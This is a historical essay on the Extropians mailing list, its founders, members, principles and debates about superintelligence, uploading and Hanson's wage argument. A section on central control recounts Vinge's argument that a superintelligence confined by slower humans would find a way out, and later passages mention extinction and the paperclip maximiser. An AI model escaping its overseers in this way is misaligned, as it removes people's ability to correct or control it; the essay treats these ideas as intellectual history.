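# The Extropians mailing list and its early debates about superintelligence

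## What the Extropians list was

The Extropians list was an email discussion group that the Extropy Institute, a small Californian non-profit, ran from 1991. Its subscribers argued about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), space travel, free markets, encryption, and what would happen once somebody built a machine smarter than any human. The list lasted until 2003, when extropy-chat replaced it. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a post introducing a browser for the original list's public archive, reports that the archive contains about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors.

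### The Institute and its Principles

Max More and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute. More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, had studied at Oxford and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, was a fellow graduate student there. In 1988 they started a magazine, *Extropy*, and printed fifty copies of the first issue. *Next Steps* (2006), the letter announcing the Institute's closure, gives 1990 as its founding year. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), by the sociologist James Hughes, gives 1992, but the Institute is more likely to be right about its own founding. According to the letter, the Institute's mission was to bring "great minds together" to work on ideas about emerging technologies, life extension and the future.

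Besides a place for discussion, More wanted a philosophy that would give people meaning without dogma. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), a statement of shared attitudes that he revised several times, he credited religion with giving people meaning and purpose but blamed it for suppressing intelligence and stifling progress. Bell had coined the philosophy's central word, "extropy", in 1988 as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More defined it as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", but gave no unit or way of measuring it. The Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy* later explained that the word was only a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish.

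Version 2.6 of the Principles, which More posted to the list on 25 July 1996, has five headings, all of which bear on AI. Boundless Expansion calls for more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the removal of every limit on what a person can become, so a mind beyond the human range is a goal from the first line. Self-Transformation meant that Extropians would start with themselves, through drugs, implants and eventually a move out of the biological body, so the first superhuman minds might well be former humans. Intelligent Technology lists artificial intelligence among the means. More predicted there that people would "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and eventually merge with them, an expectation that gives people less reason to ask whether the machines will be friendly.

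Dynamic Optimism, which More renamed Practical Optimism in 1998, was the rule that Extropians should acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking, and should look for solutions. List members called the opposite vice "disasterbation", which More's (2001) glossary of the group's coinages defines as idle fantasy about catastrophes with no thought for how likely they are or how to prevent them. Read literally, the definition does not cover anyone who estimates the odds and looks for a remedy.

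The fifth principle, Spontaneous Order, concerns order that arises from many separate choices without anyone planning the whole, as prices do in a market. It was a later addition. On 7 August 1996, Hal Finney (1996) wrote in *Re: The Extropian Principles* that he had found an early message from More about the Principles while rereading very old posts. The message had a principle called Cooperative Diversity in place of Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Finney, a programmer, had joined the list in August 1991, the month in which More believed it began. *The Extropian Principles V. 2.01* (More, 1992), dated 7 August 1992, includes both Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order, so More probably added them within the list's first year.

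Members disagreed about how far the Principles bound anyone. In a July 1996 thread, *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More hoped to broaden the appeal of extropian ideas, while the economist Robin Hanson wanted to find out what members had in common and had no interest in promoting an idea that most of them did not share. Another member, Kurt Rongey, thought that if More had invented the term "extropian", its definition was his until he gave it up. More kept revising the text, and *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More 1998) replaced Boundless Expansion with Perpetual Progress and Spontaneous Order with a milder principle called Open Society, and added headings for self-direction and rational thinking. In October 2000, in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a subscriber found the new version redundant and boring and regretted losing three phrases he had been "chanting over the years".

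### How the list worked

People joined the list by emailing a one-line command to a program called Majordomo. Subscribers then received every message sent to the list's address, and replies went to all of them unless the writer chose to address one person. To answer a post, a subscriber copied the relevant lines, put ">" in front of each, and typed a response underneath. The reply kept the original subject line with "Re:" before it, and messages under the same subject formed a thread.

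In his post about the old Principles, Finney also called "spontaneous" a poor word, since in some sense everything that happens is spontaneous, governments included. Four days later More (1996) replied under the same subject line, copying that passage and answering below it. He wrote that governments might result from a kind of spontaneous order without being examples of one. Markets are ordered by property rights and price signals, he argued, and he could not think what would play that part in the growth of states. Replies like this let a modern reader see the claim and the answer together, though they include only the lines the replier chose to quote.

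Perry Metzger started the list and very soon turned it over to others, according to More's *Re: History/archive of list* (1996). The list was private for its first five years. Members had to ask a poster's permission before forwarding a message, as Tim Freeman explained to a newer subscriber in *History/archive of list* (1996), and there was no public archive. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel remembered getting thirty free days on the list, followed by an annual fee, which he declined to pay. The journalist Jim McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list in *The Tomorrow People* (1995), his profile of the group for the *Observer*.

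In July 1996 the list moved to a new server and its public archive opened. Greg Burch (1998), writing as a director of the Institute in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, said that the fee had ended with the change of server. He placed the change a little over three years earlier, which is about a year too early according to the dates on the posts. He also noticed that early subscribers had mostly known each other off the list, while many later ones had never met the founders or one another. Most of what survives comes from the later, more open period.

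### What members had read

David McFadzean (1996), the list's manager, posted its welcome message in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. It included a passage by Finney warning that the answer to newcomers' questions was usually going to be "first read the book". Both the welcome message and More's Principles recommended *Engines of Creation* by Eric Drexler and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Much of the list's vocabulary comes from these two men and the novelist Vernor Vinge.

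Drexler wrote about nanotechnology, which on the list meant machines built precisely at the molecular scale. Moravec wrote about robots and the future of human intelligence, and he told the Institute's first conference in 1994 that robots would inevitably supersede people. More's glossary defines uploading as the transfer of a personality, with its memories, knowledge, values and desires, from the brain to a suitable computer. More said that an uploaded person could upgrade their intelligence more easily and keep a backup in case of accident.

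A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human's. Members usually wrote "SI" or "Power", a word from Vinge's fiction. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind different in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what was coming.

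Vinge argued that technology would create minds greater than ours, and said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those minds would then drive progress, including the design of still greater minds, on shorter and shorter time scales. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had called this an "intelligence explosion". The result would be the Singularity, a point past which our existing models of the world stop working. Vinge saw superhuman minds as the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without them fast progress would bring only a glut of riches. More's looser definition in the Principles described a time when everything would be so different, and changing so fast, that nobody could foresee life beyond it. He attributed this expectation to "some of us". Members who said they believed in the Singularity could therefore mean quite different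 things.

Takeoff is the transition from human-level to superhuman intelligence. A hard takeoff is very fast, perhaps taking days, and a soft one is gradual. Vinge called it a "runaway" in the essay and leaned towards a hard takeoff. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, "or a day or two".

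### Why central control was unwelcome

Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes of superintelligence and thought it might not be the worst. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence locked up, as Drexler had proposed. He compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, which would be minutes to the masters, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge thought building strict rules into the machine would not help either, because the rules would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He argued that a government ban would also fail, because the economic and military advantage of each advance was so great that forbidding it only ensured that someone else got there first.

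Most Extropians held principles that made it hard for them to take all this as a case for a very strong authority over AI. More's 1996 Principles reject coercion even for "the good of the whole" or for a person's own protection, and promise resistance to states that impose their own judgments about the safety of self-experimentation. More favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies, but he wanted the caution to be voluntary. Besides the moral objection, he made one about knowledge, which he took from free-market economics. He argued that no group of experts can grasp the complexity of an economy or a society, that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, and that central command shuts down the experiments and dissent from which people learn. Applied to AI, this is an argument for having many developers rather than a single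 supervised project.

This argument has a gap, which is easy to see in the 1998 version, where More says that experts cannot control a society of "other individuals like themselves". A superintelligence would not be like the others, and the claim that no planner could know enough is much weaker when the planner is vastly cleverer than everyone it plans for. The economic objection to coercion therefore needs a new defence, though the moral objection still holds.

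More's politics were common on the list. According to the welcome message, many subscribers called themselves libertarians, and in it Finney told newcomers that arguing for the merits of government on the list was a waste of everyone's time. Hughes reports a poll of list participants from early 2002 in which 56 per cent chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance" as their politics. More than 80 per cent were men and more than half were under thirty. Hughes also complained that members generally dismissed talk of technological catastrophe, treating the dangers as easy to fix or as worth accepting for the rewards. That describes the official mood fairly well, but not all of the list's discussions. In 1999, people on the list argued over whether nanotechnology would kill everyone before AI arrived.

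### Two portraits

Outsiders began to notice the group in 1994, when the journalist Ed Regis attended the first conference and wrote "Meet the Extropians" for *Wired*. According to Hughes, the article greatly raised the group's visibility. McClellan's *Observer* profile followed in March 1995, under a headline that presented the Extropians as a Californian cult. He spent a Sunday at a members' meeting in Los Angeles, heard one man describe the several bodies he hoped to occupy after uploading, and compared the group's plan for an all-good-news television programme to Soviet reports on tractor production. The next morning he put his more serious doubts to More: that Extropians had too much faith in technology, that they were elitists, and that their future would benefit a rich few in the West. More replied that they were only testing ideas and that the gains would trickle down to everyone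 in the long run. McClellan was not persuaded, but he observed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. His article does not mention dangerous machines.

In an essay of September 2000, Goertzel shared the Extropians' enthusiasm for technology and their irritation with governments that restricted it. He opposed the alliance of transhumanism, the project of moving beyond the human condition by technical means, with a libertarianism he called simplistic and uncompassionate. His main evidence was a 1993 interview in which the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of advanced robots. Moravec called them largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel could not reconcile this with the benevolent posthumans More wrote about. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the remark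 did not come from the list and Goertzel himself conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

Goertzel's other evidence was the response to a message he had posted to the list some years earlier, suggesting that compassion might be an ethical universal that holds across cultures and even species. He hoped for a deep discussion, but by his account he got a little flaming and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist of rational selfishness, before the others went back to their previous topics. He still thought people should read the Extropians, because they had considered parts of the future more thoroughly than almost anyone. He imagined cyborg despots one day selling air by the cubic metre and citing Extropian texts to show that humans were obsolete anyway. But he saw very little risk of the group's ideas dominating the future, and was glad that it was a fringe group.

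## Who took part and where they went

The public archive has about 2,000 authors, but a much smaller group kept the arguments about superintelligence going. A few of them went on to run research institutes or design early forms of digital money. Several of the celebrities now named as members were guests at the Institute's conferences, which does not mean they took part in the list's debates.

The list was not always busy. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded a week's figures from the list's private period to Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and politics. That week, 21 people sent 24 messages, and More wrote the most text. Wilson joked to Tim, almost certainly the Cypherpunks co-founder Timothy May, that the list had gone quiet since Tim left. Judging by the size of the archive, traffic after 1996 averaged more than forty messages a day. Some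 of the newcomers had read about the group in *Wired*. In *Re: Introduction...* (1996), one subscriber wrote of having held most of the group's ideas before seeing the article, and Chris Hind replied that the same was true of him.

### The best-known regulars

Max More finished his doctorate in 1995 and ran the Institute as its president. His signature in *EXTRO-5* (More 2001), a request for advice about conference speakers, lists a second job as senior content architect at ManyWorlds, a company that helped sponsor the conference.

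Hal Finney, a member since August 1991, recalled that his first message was about the book *The Big Bang Never Happened*. He had worked on the early development of PGP, a program for encrypting email. Nick Szabo was interested in both cryptography and law. His main idea was the smart contract, an agreement that software carries out by itself. One example was a car sold on credit whose key works only while the buyer keeps up the payments.

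In March 1995, McClellan's *Observer* profile called Robin Hanson chief among the thinkers in the Institute's magazine. He was writing about the consequences of uploading and about "idea futures", markets in which people would bet on disputed questions so that the prices showed which answers deserved belief. By April 2000 he was an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia. That month another member posted a link to an article about the Extropians. In *Re: Another Post-humaninty Critique*, Hanson (2000) replied "If only it were true" to the article's description of them as wealthy Los Angeles transhumanists who put massive sums into research against ageing.

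In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, wrote to a man whom *Fortune* had quoted on nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) shared the letter with the list. He said other members had talked about inviting the man to join, but nobody had contacted him because actually doing something was a foreign concept to them. The letter includes a short argument for the Singularity. Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, each doubling takes eighteen months of their own time, which passes faster as they speed up, so on the calendar the doublings take eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half. These add up to three years, after which computing power "goes to infinity". Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12, a gap of about seventeen doublings or twenty-five years, and gave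 a date of roughly 2025. He also told the man that the arguments were "actually totally implausible" and referred him to a web page with a longer version.

Yudkowsky had missed the whole private period. In June 1999 he still thought the list had begun in 1996, until Harvey Newstrom corrected him. He was horrified to learn that nobody had archived the early days (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Re: Nextropians*).

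Wei Dai, a cryptographer, arrived in September 1997. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists 22 threads that he started on the Extropians list between then and August 2003. The count leaves out most of his replies. His first thread was about probability when a person can be copied, and the second, four days later, was titled "tunneling through the Singularity". A month after his first thread, he filed a patent for Microsoft on a method for faster decryption.

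Nick Bostrom was in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics in October 1997. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) told the list that he was about to meet the philosopher David Pearce to plan a transhumanist association for Britain. When someone asked how extropianism differed from transhumanism, Bostrom answered that extropianism included the political doctrine that "something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing", so every extropian was a transhumanist but not the reverse. Two years later he spoke at the Institute's conference, representing the World Transhumanist Association.

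Anders Sandberg belonged to Aleph, the Swedish transhumanist society, and lectured on extending human memory and intelligence at the 1997 conference. He also made pictures of future technology. In November 2001, a member confused him with Yudkowsky. Sandberg (2001) took it well in *Re: Curse you, Eric Drexler*, and remarked that he had to be careful about scale in research but not in pictures. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, wrote *The Spike*, one of the first popular books about the Singularity.

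### The less famous regulars

Dan Clemmensen, Eugene Leitl, den Otter, Billy Brown, Samantha Atkins, Damien Sullivan, Mitchell Porter and Michael Lorrey did much of the arguing. Their biographies are much harder to write because a post came with only an email address and whatever signature its writer chose to add, and many writers added nothing about their work. Den Otter did not give a first name. Porter was posting from an Australian address in February 1997, when he wrote *whoops* (Porter, 1997) after sending a private message to the whole list by mistake.

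The eight belong in this history, although none of them later became as well known as Bostrom or Yudkowsky. On the list, a professor's message arrived in the same form as anyone else's, and a programmer with no publications could answer it within the hour.

In February 1999, Yudkowsky proposed a filter for newcomers that would let through any message approved by one of the "most prominent Extropians". He suggested More, Sandberg and Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer who later rewrote Wikipedia's software, as the judges. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and an active member of the Institute, called this adolescent and told him to contribute to the Institute instead. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Improving the list* that he had picked only three people from a larger group, which also included Vita-More, Broderick and Eric Watt Forste. Yudkowsky was not sure whether Forste was still subscribed,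 and he left himself out of the group because he thought he had not been around long enough.

### Minsky, Kurzweil, Drexler and Assange

None of these four is among the six people Yudkowsky named. All of them appear in Wikipedia's list of eleven "notable members", which *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats. Part of the claim goes back at least to 2000, when Goertzel counted Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil among the well-known names "behind the movement". His looser description fits these three better than membership of the mailing list does.

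Minsky, one of the founders of AI as an academic field, was a guest at Extropy Institute's conferences. According to the institute's *Conferences & Summits*, he gave the keynote in 1995, on why Freud was the first good AI theorist, and returned in 1997 for a panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a Singularity. He also came up as a topic on the mailing list, where Molloy (2001) forwarded a news story about him, *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense*, in September 2001. Some months earlier, members had been hearing rumours that he and Yudkowsky had fought at an event of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Yudkowsky posted his own account, *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, because the rumours were affecting people who might have invited him to speak. In a follow-up, he insisted that the correct rumour was that Minsky had snapped at him, not that "sparks flew".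 He asked readers to forward his version wherever people were discussing the incident.

Drexler was the keynote speaker in 1997, with a talk called "How to be Cautious and Conservative". Kurzweil, an inventor and popular writer on the future, gave the keynote in June 2001 and published the video, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2001), on his website the next month. An invitation to speak does not establish whether someone read the list or wrote to it. In March 2001, More asked members to assess nineteen possible speakers, including Minsky, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer John McCarthy. He wanted the replies in private because "some of the above persons are on this list". Yudkowsky and Sandberg were also among the nineteen, so he may have meant only them.

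Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, subscribed to the list but was unhappy with it. In February 2000, Assange (2000) asked whether there was a moderated or filtered version without people such as the "area 51 debutantes". By November he was reading one, and in *Approval Procedure*, Assange (2000) objected to a new rule requiring non-members of the Institute to give their real names and telephone numbers. He mentioned there that he had given up on the main list "long ago". Giulio Prisco, a long-standing member, writes in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that Assange "lurked, and occasionally participated". This fits the two messages but gives no reason to think he took part in the debates about AI.

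### Who was scarce

Professional AI researchers were rare in the discussion. More listed nineteen possible speakers for the Institute's 2001 conference, some confirmed and others not yet contacted. They included Minsky, McCarthy, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland, and Doug Lenat, who was building a giant database of common sense. The conference programme lists two panels on superintelligence, including one called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". Of the nineteen, only Yudkowsky and Sandberg sat on these panels. The other panellists were More, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, the novelist Marc Stiegler, Michael Korns and John Smart.

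Members who argued about how an artificial mind would behave seldom had to answer someone who had spent years trying to make one work. There were some exceptions on the list's edges. Voss was building AI for a living, and so was Goertzel, who had declined to pay the membership fee. Simon Levy presented a neural network simulator at the first conference in 1994. Other researchers may have read the list without posting.

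Hughes's poll showed that men far outnumbered women on the list, and the conference programmes suggest that the imbalance was worse on AI than on other subjects. Women spoke at the conferences about the biology of ageing, art, gender, environmentalism and resistance to authority, but all eleven people who sat on the AI panels from 1997 to 2001 were men. Samantha Atkins was one of the few women who regularly argued about superintelligence on the list. Vita-More had more influence within the organisation and was its president by 2004.

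### Where they went

Several people from this circle went on to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom was already at the university when he wrote *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). *The Singularity Summit* (nemorathwald, 2006), a blogger's list of speakers for a meeting at Stanford, named him as the institute's director. Sandberg, a regular on the list, joined him there, and Drexler, who had been a conference guest, later did too. The EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* describes Drexler as a former senior research fellow at the institute who had turned to the risks of AI. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

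The list had a more direct link to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and Brian Atkins was also posting to the Extropians list that year. In 2001 the institute helped sponsor the Extropy Institute's conference. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky later shaped the investor Peter Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of the founders of the London AI company DeepMind, and helped connect the company with Thiel.

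Hanson stayed in academic economics at George Mason and kept arguing with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would arrive. Max More moved into cryonics and ran the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which stores frozen bodies and heads, from 2010 to 2020. Alcor preserved Finney on 28 August 2014. More announced it to the list and said he looked forward to throwing a party when Finney was revived.

Finney had by then become famous as the first person to receive a payment in Bitcoin, the digital currency that someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced in October 2008. Finney, Szabo and Dai had each worked on an earlier scheme for electronic money. Each has been rumoured to be Nakamoto, and all three denied it. Nakamoto made the announcement on a cryptography mailing list belonging to Perry Metzger, who had started the Extropians list seventeen years earlier. Turing Church treats all this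 as evidence that Bitcoin has extropian roots. But Dai announced his scheme, b-money, on the Cypherpunks list, where he also started most of his threads about cryptography. On the Extropians list he mostly started threads about probability, personal identity and values. The same people belonged to both groups, so it is hard to say which deserves the credit. Dai's extropian interests led more clearly to his later work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

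One administrator of the list reportedly went on to work at an early AI company. According to *The Future Is Extropian*, a summary of a historical essay by someone writing as Axios, Axios administered the Extropians list in 1996, was a director of the Institute from 2001 to 2004, and worked with Voss and Shane Legg at Voss's company, a2i2, from 2001 to 2003. The connection would be notable because Legg later co-founded DeepMind. Axios is very probably David McFadzean. More named McFadzean as the new list administrator in July 1996, and McFadzean spoke about a web version of idea futures at the 1995 conference, which fits Axios's memory of meeting Finney through Idea Futures. The job at a2i2 is plausible because Voss regularly spoke at the same conferences, but the dates and the work with Legg rest on Axios's word alone. The summary also raises the question of how much of the essay is credit-claiming.

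### The reunion of January 2026

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online on 9 January 2026 to debate AI again. Voss introduced the discussion. In a commentary for it, Kurzweil predicted that people would come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science had proved it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the debate from an openly transhumanist perspective.

Yudkowsky had moved furthest from his old position. On the list he had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but he now argued that if anyone built it with present methods, everyone would die. He had once promoted Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to remain benevolent towards humans. He now regarded that project as a failure, because nobody can inspect large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, well enough to know why they do what they do. He proposed a treaty under which the United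 States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war.

More's position had changed much less. He stressed the danger of not building advanced AI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might help to prevent that. Yudkowsky's opponents also rejected his demand for perfect safety. They preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, expecting one layer to catch what another missed, and some hoped that people could keep up with AI by enhancing their own brains. Mindplex attributes these arguments to the other participants in general, so Sandberg's own view is less clear. He and Yudkowsky both thought they might have invented the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity because it can make paperclips out of people's atoms.

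Vita-More said that the four of them were all good people and had known each other for decades, but "we're not aligned". She was using a term from AI research, where "alignment" means getting a machine to share human values.

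## Uploads, copies and wages: the debate around Hanson's 1994 paper

Many Extropians hoped to become superhuman by uploading, and list members repeatedly argued about whether a copy of a person is that person and what the copy would earn. Robin Hanson started the argument about earnings. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted that copying would push wages down sharply, and recommended letting it happen anyway. The Institute's magazine published it after Finney, More, Moravec, Szabo and Vinge had commented on drafts. Many of the earlier discussions behind the paper had taken place on the list.

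### Why uploads might come first

After nine years in AI research, Hanson thought that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. He expected computers to keep improving in the meantime and to reach roughly the power of a human brain before anyone could write a mind to run on them.

Uploading would produce a mind without anyone having to program it. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding the program, as long as they understand its language. Similarly, a scientist who could model the brain's small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) would not need to know how they produce a mind. The scientist would take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. If the models of the units were good enough, the upload would respond as the original person would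 have. Hanson accepted that some people would doubt that the upload felt anything, but it would act as if it did, and he expected many people to believe it.

Hanson argued that skilled human labour would stay valuable until somebody built human-level AI, so an upload that could do skilled work would be worth a lot of money. He thought the change would begin the day investors realised this.

### Why copying lowers wages

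Over the past few centuries, average wealth has risen even as the population has grown. Hanson did not think this had to last. In September 1996, in a thread called *The Poor Masses*, Hara Ra observed that population growth slows in every country with a good standard of living. Hanson replied that he would not count on that too much, because groups with large families should dominate in the long run. His paper gives the example of the Hutterites, an American religious group who had averaged nine children per family for a century. He saw more hope in the economy soon growing faster than people could possibly have babies, but "with uploads, this limit should go away". Dan Clemmensen asked why uploads would multiply any faster than "meat" humans, and Hanson answered that they were digital and so presumably easy to copy.

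A copy of an upload needs no childhood or training. Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on a lawyer's wage. The copy can start in debt for its own brain and body if the wage covers the repayments. She agrees to further copies as long as the wage stays high enough.

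In an invented example, 1,000 human lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and running one upload costs $10,000 a year. Clients always spend $100 million a year on legal work, so the wage is $100 million divided by the number of lawyers, including uploads. All the humans keep practicing, and the copies are exactly as good at the work.

| Copies at work | All lawyers | Yearly wage | Wage minus running cost |
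| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

As long as a copy earns more than it costs, somebody can profit by making another. Copying stops at 9,000 copies, when the wage has fallen to the running cost. If cheaper hardware then cuts that cost to $5,000, copying resumes and continues until there are 19,000 copies. An upload who refuses to copy herself for less than $50,000 cannot prevent this if a few others will accept less.

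Hanson thought wages might stop falling when no capable upload considered a copy worth making, or when a poorer upload could no longer work properly. He expected the reluctance to make copies to fade, because the uploads willing to work for the least would soon make up most of the population. His argument doesn't require uploads to be fast, although he expected them to be. He estimated that a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than ours, though it would use 16 watts and glow.

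Hanson still wanted to allow uploading, because total wealth would rise. People who owned a broad mix of property, including shares in firms that lent to uploads, could get richer even if they lost their wages. He advised readers to diversify, and told politicians that taxing uploads would be better than banning them. He conceded in a footnote that, counted per copy, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also argued that delay would increase inequality. If the hardware was already cheap when uploading arrived, copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

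### The objections of July 2000

The list returned to the paper in July 2000. In *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) reduced his case to one premise. He assumed that running an upload would become cheaper than hiring a person while human labour was still valuable, and well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. If so, companies would make most of the first uploads, and those uploads would take the best positions.

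Robert Bradbury raised several objections to the premise. He thought cheap hardware would take a while to arrive, and that nanotechnology might make living, and therefore labour, cheap before then. He suggested that environmentalists might persuade the public to prefer services from "real people", and he asked what use 15,000 copies of one accountant would be. Hanson replied that wages had been rising for centuries while computer costs had been falling for decades. He called the idea about environmentalists crazy, arguing that no amount of preaching would make people hire a human for $50,000 a year when an upload cost $500. He also said that a copy of the accountant only had to be as good as a well-paid human to earn as much.

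Bradbury's best argument was that investors would have little reason to pay for the destructive method if medical nanotechnology soon let people upload themselves gradually and safely. Hanson could only answer that he expected costs to fall gradually and had put the words "substantially before" in his premise for this reason.

Another critic argued that an upload spends its wages, so each copy adds to the demand for labour as well as the supply, just as ordinary population growth does. Hanson answered that fast population growth "is what makes all the difference". He did not explain why in the post, but in the 1994 paper he argued that copies could multiply far faster than the wealth they had to share.

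Finney raised the most damaging objection. Each upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand each. Yet each might still agree to make one or two more copies of itself, and together they would end up in the world they liked less. Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality. Hanson replied within the hour that this one was merely "pecuniary", meaning it worked through prices. In a competitive market, buyers gain what sellers lose from a lower price, so there is no net harm.

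The invented lawyer example supports part of each man's argument. When the wage falls from $100,000 to $10,000, the 1,000 human lawyers lose $90 million a year between them. Clients get ten times as much legal work for the same money. The standard measure of their gain, the area beside the demand curve between the two wages, is $100 million times the natural logarithm of 10, or about $230 million. They could compensate every human lawyer and still be $140 million ahead. But the 9,000 copies earn only enough to live on, and Finney was asking about their lives. This main disagreement is ethical, and economics cannot settle it. Hanson replied that people who argue against extra children mostly rely on an ethical rule that puts average wealth first, however few people are left to enjoy it.

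Finney also asked what would happen if uploads counted equally when governments shared out the gains. Hanson said that some redistribution would leave "every creature, upload or not" better off. Bradbury objected that people did not expect to have to compete with their own children. Hanson then argued that competition produces losers, but that in simple models the winners gain more than the losers lose, so transfers could make everyone better off. He admitted that governments typically do not arrange such transfers, and proposed private diversification as a fallback.

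Diversification protects people who already own something, but it does much less for a copy that starts life owing money for its own body. Paying every copy an income would make copying more attractive and so produce more copies to pay. Some limit on copying seems necessary if the typical upload is to live well.

Hanson allowed for a few limits. Families of copies might centralise the decision to copy and charge well above running costs to recover the expense of training. In a remark in *Racing Toward the Spike*, he says that an upload who limited its copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth", although the typical copy would still live near subsistence. In October 1997, Anders Sandberg questioned Hanson's assumption that a mind could only be copied whole. He thought this was likely to be true at first, but expected things to "get interesting" once people could take minds apart.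 He also thought uploads could trade in knowledge, experiences and virtual environments as well as labour.

Participants also disagreed about whether voters would permit uploads. Finney expected people who were losing their jobs to vote for restrictions. Hanson asked how hard other nations would try to stop a country that allowed uploads and made most of its citizens rich. Peter McCluskey compared uploads to animals. He guessed that if animals suddenly became able to replace 30 or 40 per cent of human labour, moral revulsion would lead to a ban almost everywhere. Hanson disagreed. He imagined Cuba or North Korea getting rich on the labour of clever apes, and doubted that other countries would invade or blockade them over it. He conceded that people might discover moral objections once their wages were in danger.

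Hanson later generalised the wage argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, whose model does not need uploads. In it, machines first raise wages by making workers more productive and eventually lower them by taking over the jobs. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) returned to uploads, which it called "ems", and kept the main claims of 1994, including the order of inventions and wages near subsistence. It mainly added detail, expanding a magazine article into a book about how copied people would live. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson still put AI built by slowly accumulating software two to four centuries away, because experienced researchers typically told him that twenty years had brought them 5 to 10 per cent of the way. This forecast has aged badly, since AI now does a great deal of skilled work and nobody has uploaded a human. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*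 (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, whose standard first reaction to Hanson's research was "No way! Impossible!", followed by years of thinking about it.

### Is the copy you?

In the economic argument, a copy is another worker. People thinking of uploading cared more about whether they would wake up as the copy. In May 2000 Harvey Newstrom began a post with "I hate to start the copy discussion again", which he called one of the list's oldest lies. That December More wondered how many times the list had discussed the question since 1991.

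John Clark thought a person was a pattern, and that the same pattern in different atoms was the same person. He wrote that he was an adjective, not a noun, the way matter behaves when it is organised "in a John K Clark-ish way". In March 1997 he compared a person and an exact copy to two phonographs playing the same symphony in step, where smashing one would not stop the music.

Finney gave a more careful argument for the pattern view on 13 November 1997. He considered a person who is already an upload. Pausing and restarting the person's program would not kill them, and neither would moving parts of it between computers on a network. So it should be safe to stop the program on one computer and resume it on another. That is the same as starting a copy and destroying the original, and Finney saw no reason why a brain made of cells should be different, except that the procedure would be harder.

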